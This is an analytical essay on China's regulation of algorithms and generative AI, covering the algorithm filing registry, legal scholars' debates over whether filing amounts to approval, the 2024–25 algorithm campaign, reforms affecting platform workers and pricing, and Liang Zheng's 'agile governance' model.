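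The cost is easier to see for small companies. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter posed as a student startup and asked consultants for help registering a generative AI product. The consultants quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) and said filings for recommendation algorithms were cheaper. Official review typically took two to five months, and a failed application could extend the wait to a year. The fee would be trivial for Alibaba, but a five-person company faces the same requirements and could run out of money while waiting.

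Companies can recover some of this cost. Many local governments give subsidies or computing vouchers to those that complete registration, though small firms cannot count on receiving them. A startup can also reduce the remaining work by building on an open model whose developer has already passed review. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) argues that time and computing power spent on ideological guardrails are unavailable for improving the models. Chinese developers have still released strong models under these rules. That counts against the prediction that regulation would cripple the industry, but it does not establish Liang's stronger claim that regulation helped, because state support and domestic competition could also explain their progress.

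### Do the rules reduce harm?

Zhang argues that the generative AI measures and local AI laws give the Chinese public little protection and that lenient regulation could allow serious accidents. The Lei Jun videos are consistent with that criticism, although one prominent failure does not show how many fakes the labels and identity checks prevented. In April 2026, more than three years after the deep synthesis provisions took effect, compliance was still incomplete, and the CAC began a national campaign against violations that included missing filings and labels.

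Better compliance would help with impersonation and fraud, but would do little about the black box problem. Viewers learn from a correct label that software made the video, but not why the model produced it. Companies describe their algorithms when they file, and Article 19 of the generative AI measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithm mechanisms to inspectors. A company should be able to say where its data came from, but if Liang is right that nobody can explain emergent abilities, it cannot explain them, however strict the requirement.

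Liang's own remedy, compulsory restriction, does not require such an explanation. The rules include some such restrictions, since companies must screen outputs and officials can suspend a service without knowing how its model works. But these powers mainly serve to control content. ChinaTalk found that the CAC rarely emphasises misuse for chemical or biological weapons, or models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, in its rules or enforcement. California's AI law, by contrast, requires companies to plan for a system that escapes human control.

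China's ethics review measures, in force since March 2026, come closer to addressing the danger Liang described. They require expert review of highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or personal health is at risk. According to The Legal 500, reviewers assess whether a model is robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks. Reviewers can test this by attacking the model, even if nobody can explain how it works.

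## How filing and disclosure have worked in practice, 2024 to 2026

The algorithm registry grew from thirty entries in August 2022 to 5,822 in November 2025. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) counted the entries and compared the registry with the register of algorithms used by British public bodies. They read seventeen official Chinese documents and nine British ones, and analysed the public entries in both registers, to study what each register is designed to do. They did not measure whether either register works, and they could not observe how Chinese officials check what companies submit.

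### What the registry contains

The Chinese entries come from 3,787 organisations, 76 percent of which have filed only one algorithm. Tencent has the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Companies that offer generative AI to the public account for 67.3 percent of entries, and suppliers of the underlying technology for another 20 percent. The remaining entries, roughly 700, cover news feeds, search rankings, content filters and dispatch systems. A small firm's chatbot and a feed with hundreds of millions of users can each count as one entry, so the totals don't show which algorithms affect the most people.

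In 2022, Sheehan and Du could not tell what the security self-assessments covered. Pi and colleagues obtained the CAC's seven templates for different types of algorithm. All seven require companies to describe how they reduce risks and protect users' rights. Companies with personalised feeds must also cover the variety of their content, those that dispatch couriers must explain how they evaluate their dispatch system's decisions, and generative AI companies must cover the security of their models and data. Separately, companies report their monthly active users and their protections for minors.

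In the separate track for large generative models, developers meet the local CAC office in person for several rounds of consultation and testing. They submit their rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage. They describe the review of ordinary filings as a procedural check.

The public sees little of what companies file. The CAC publishes each algorithm's name, type, company, product, purpose and filing number in batches of Word documents. Liu Tianlong (2025) reports in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that people can also look up an algorithm on the filing site and read about its basic principles. That helps someone who already knows which algorithm to look for, but Pi and colleagues found no tool for searching or filtering the whole registry, so comparing all the dispatch algorithms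 requires combining the files by hand.

The British register publishes much more about far fewer systems. It held about eighty records by 2025, in a searchable database with fields for data sources, risks and impact assessments. However, no outside body verifies the records, and a department that fails to file faces no penalty. In one record, the police described a tool for grading the risk of domestic abuse, listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the record to show that the tool was on hold.

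### Whether filing is a form of approval

Pi and colleagues conclude that algorithm filing in China works as approval before market entry, and write that deploying an algorithm without a filing number is illegal. The 2022 recommendation provisions are less strict, because they let providers file up to ten working days after a service starts.

Chinese drafters also use a different word for prior approval, as in the CAC's draft revision of the Measures for Internet Information Services (2026). Under Article 8, nobody may run an internet information service without approval (核准) from the telecoms authority. Under Article 16, the service completes a filing (备案) with the police within thirty days after it connects to the network, so a filing in this sense reports something that has already started.

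The finding is more accurate for developers of large models, whose official testing is a substantive review. It is also more accurate for companies that depend on app stores. Some stores require a filing number before they list a new app, so these companies get little benefit from the ten-day period for filing after launch.

Local subsidies are another reason to file. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, although the notice they cite comes from Nanshan, one of the city's districts. The registry has therefore grown partly because companies want subsidies and access to app stores, so its growth is poor evidence of how closely officials supervise the algorithms in it.

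### Legal scholars' objections to filing

The same uncertainty divides Chinese legal scholars. Liu, a master's student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law when the article appeared, describes four views of what filing is:

- **A licence.** A company may not offer the service until officials have accepted its filing.
- **A confirmation.** The state formally recognises the company's status, and users can rely on that.
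- **A notification.** Officials must accept any complete file, and the company stays responsible for the algorithm's risks.
- **A factual act.** Officials collect information that they may use in later enforcement, but the filing itself changes nobody's rights.

Liu prefers the last view and rejects the first, partly because a barrier to entry would hold back technology. But Liu also wants strict review and approval before launch, which would amount to a licence. Liu cites the ten-day deadline to support this, even though that deadline allows companies to file after launch.

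Liu's account of the system's defects is more convincing. To find out whether they must file, companies have to use the definition of the public opinion test in the CAC's separate rules on security assessments. Those rules cover forums, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people. Few public-facing services are clearly outside that definition. Officials check the form of a filing without examining its substance, and companies largely decide what to publish. Liu also complains that the requirements are too uniform. The seven templates partly address this because they vary by type of algorithm, but they don't vary by level of risk.

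Liu proposes ranking algorithms by risk and by their effect on the public interest, and requiring a licence for those that companies cannot explain. Liu also proposes a list of the secrets that companies may withhold and a channel for the public to report problems. But companies could use algorithms they had developed themselves without filing or disclosing anything, provided the algorithms were explainable. This exemption would undermine the other proposals, because the biggest platforms build their own systems and some of the most influential algorithms could therefore drop out of the registry.

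*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a study of filing for generative AI, finds that the authorities do not fully perform their duties. It recommends procedural review when a company files, followed by random and remote inspections that take account of the company's compliance record. It also recommends that agencies share filing information. Inspection after filing suits the technology better than Liu's stricter approval, because companies keep updating their models and the approved version can soon be out of date.

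### The 2024–25 campaign and platforms' explanations

In a special campaign from November 2024 to February 2025, officials did examine algorithms already in use. Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao writes in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* that the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and three other agencies issued the notice on 12 November 2024. The campaign targeted information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, harm to platform workers, price discrimination against regular customers and a lack of services that benefit users. The 2022 provisions already covered trending lists, workers and prices, so nearly three years of filing had not resolved these problems.

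Companies had to inspect their own algorithms by the end of December. Officials would verify the results in January and complete an in-depth assessment by 14 February, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*. The public could report problems by email until the same date, as TechNode noted in *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). The notice came with a checklist more specific than the provisions, covering how users choose their interests, how companies manage user tags and whether measures against addiction work.

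Platforms responded with new features and promises. Douyin let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu added an "Explore More" button (Dou 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*). A CAC official acknowledged that some features were ineffective, that recommended content was often poor and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. The short-video app Kuaishou planned to direct 100 billion yuan worth of user traffic to trustworthy, high-quality material in 2025 as part of its "positive algorithm" initiative (Sixth Tone, *Positive Spin*). This might make feeds more varied, but it could also fill them with content that officials favour.

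Douyin first published an explanation of its algorithm in April 2025. One of its engineers said the app hardly uses tags for videos or users, as Wang Xiaowei of *Securities Times* reported in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (2025). Neural networks instead predict directly whether a user will, for example, finish or like a video. This explanation is more informative than Weibo's formula in the registry. If the engineer is correct, the Article 17 right to delete tags is less useful to Douyin users, who could delete every tag and see much the same feed.

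Critics told *Securities Times* that some disclosures amounted to publicity. Some companies described their improvements but not their core rules, and claimed without any third-party check that their algorithms were ethical. One investor doubted that platforms would do much about price discrimination or information cocoons where their business models depend on them. Trade secrets are another obstacle. Cao Wei, a law professor, told Sixth Tone that public oversight had to be balanced against intellectual property.

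In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms under its supervision to publish the rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. It collected the explanations on its WeChat account, starting with Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Article 16 already required nearly the same information, but the order made the explanations easier to find and compare. The order may not have made them more accurate, because the companies still wrote them.

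### Platform work and prices in 2026

In 2026 the authorities focused on what the CAC calls lifestyle service platforms, which include those for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping and travel. The CAC issued a trial "negative list" of harmful algorithm practices in January and discussed it with 19 major platforms in early February, MLex reported in *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

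The general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council then issued guidelines in April. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026), they urge platforms to give workers the right to know the algorithm rules, help set them and choose them. Platforms must consult trade unions and workers' representatives on pay and estimated task times. The guidelines also call for regular audits and strict algorithm filing.

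By May, major platforms had introduced 63 measures under the negative list, according to a CAC statement covered in Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reported that 14 platforms had made 139 commitments. In September, an official of the party's Central Society Work Department said a related clean-up had grown from eight key platforms in 2025 to 25, according to *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). By 10 November, 18 freight, ride-hailing, delivery and parcel companies had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers, according to 中国青年网's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026).

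These figures count measures, promises and signatures. The table separates what companies promised from what officials or news outlets say has changed.

| Issue | Promise | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for late delivery | Meituan said in 2025 that it would phase them out by the end of the year | Largely gone by May 2026, according to the CAC; ended completely at Meituan and Taobao's instant shopping service by November, according to 中国青年网 |
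| Allocation of orders | Several platforms will not discriminate by gender, age or past orders | An official told reporters in September that unreasonable allocation had eased, without giving figures |
| Delivery deadlines | More flexible delivery windows | Some places stop the clock while couriers wait at red lights |
| Pay | SF Express will announce major changes to income 30 days ahead; the freight company Huolala will cut its overall commission to about 9 percent | Didi and its rival T3 have written the local hourly minimum wage into contracts |
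| Prices | No different prices under "identical transaction conditions" based on browsing history, purchasing power or past spending | None reported |

Most of the reported changes rest on statements by officials or companies. One courier's account gives more direct evidence about Meituan's rule that forces couriers offline after 12 hours of deliveries. Wan Denghui told *Workers' Daily* (2026) that he felt less tired, after the app had logged him out more than 200 times in little over a year. The limit clearly works in his case, but he kept reaching it because couriers earn more by delivering more.

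The pricing promise is the hardest to check because, as in the Hunan delivery-fee case, a platform could charge two people differently without breaking it if the platform could point to a change in demand between their orders.

Regulation may not be the only reason platforms changed how they treat couriers. JD.com entered food delivery in 2025 and offered couriers social insurance, and a researcher told *Securities Times* that this competition also pushed Meituan towards rewarding couriers instead of fining them. The CAC acknowledged in May 2026 that some platforms corrected problems selectively or refused to act until their competitors did. A company that relaxes its delivery deadlines alone may lose customers to a faster rival, which is a reason to prefer industry-wide agreements.

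China is preparing more general rules. In June 2026 seven departments announced a plan for 2026 to 2028 that includes making platform algorithms more transparent, according to Yicai's *七部门* (2026). The CAC's draft Measures for Internet Information Services, open for comment until 2 August, are an administrative regulation, so they would have more legal weight than the existing algorithm rules. A new section would bar companies from forcing users to accept AI services or using algorithms to evade supervision, and would strengthen the protection of platform workers, Yicai reported. Serious offenders could lose the right to provide internet information services, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). Large platforms would have far more reason to fear that penalty than the small fines in the recommendation provisions.

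### Liang's account of flexible governance

While these measures were taking shape, Liang described China's approach in general terms in *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (2025), an article for the state newspaper *China Daily*. He argued that existing AI governance could no longer keep pace with the technology. He wrote that China's domestic system consists of law, technical standards and ethical guidelines. He added that China was exploring a "flexible governance model" in which government, scientists and industry manage risks together and adapt as AI changes.

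A Chinese summary of the article on a Tsinghua University website calls this model *minjie zhili* (敏捷治理), or agile governance, in which the authorities issue narrow rules early and revise them as the technology changes. Liu traces the concept to a 2018 World Economic Forum white paper and treats algorithm filing as a Chinese example of it. In Liu's version, companies report difficulties, regulators correct the rules, and the process repeats.

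In a keynote speech in April 2026, Liang said that China had moved towards a more institutionalised, scenario-based and systematic model, and placed algorithm regulation alongside data security and ethical standards, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). He called for a "dynamic balance between development and risk prevention". Neither his article nor his institute's summary of the speech discusses filing or a general AI law.

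"Scenario-based" accurately describes the rules. The authorities have written separate rules for recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI, and the negative list applies only to lifestyle platforms. The seven self-assessment templates extend the same approach to filing. Standards also matter, as Liang says. A 2025 national standard on generative AI is now the practical benchmark for registering large models.

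The evidence for flexibility is mixed. Pi and colleagues show that the CAC could keep adding duties to the filing system without building a new one each time. It extended filing to deep synthesis and generative AI, and added labelling to the process in 2025. But regulators who can add rules quickly may still take years to correct a known problem. In July 2021, seven agencies told delivery platforms to relax their deadlines, but the CAC could not report that late fines had largely disappeared until May 2026.

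"Institutionalised" fits less well, because much of the pressure on platforms came from a three-month campaign, a trial list and voluntary promises, and large models still go through an offline review without a clear legal basis. In May 2025 the CAC promised regular inspections, which would be closer to what Liang describes, but a year later it was still planning special inspections "when necessary".

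Liang's model also leaves out some of the people affected. He says government, scientists and industry should manage risk together. The April 2026 guidelines gave unions and workers' representatives a role in setting the rules, and the agreements signed by November covered pay, fines and appeals. Customers have no comparable role, and the promise on prices is the only one with no reported result.
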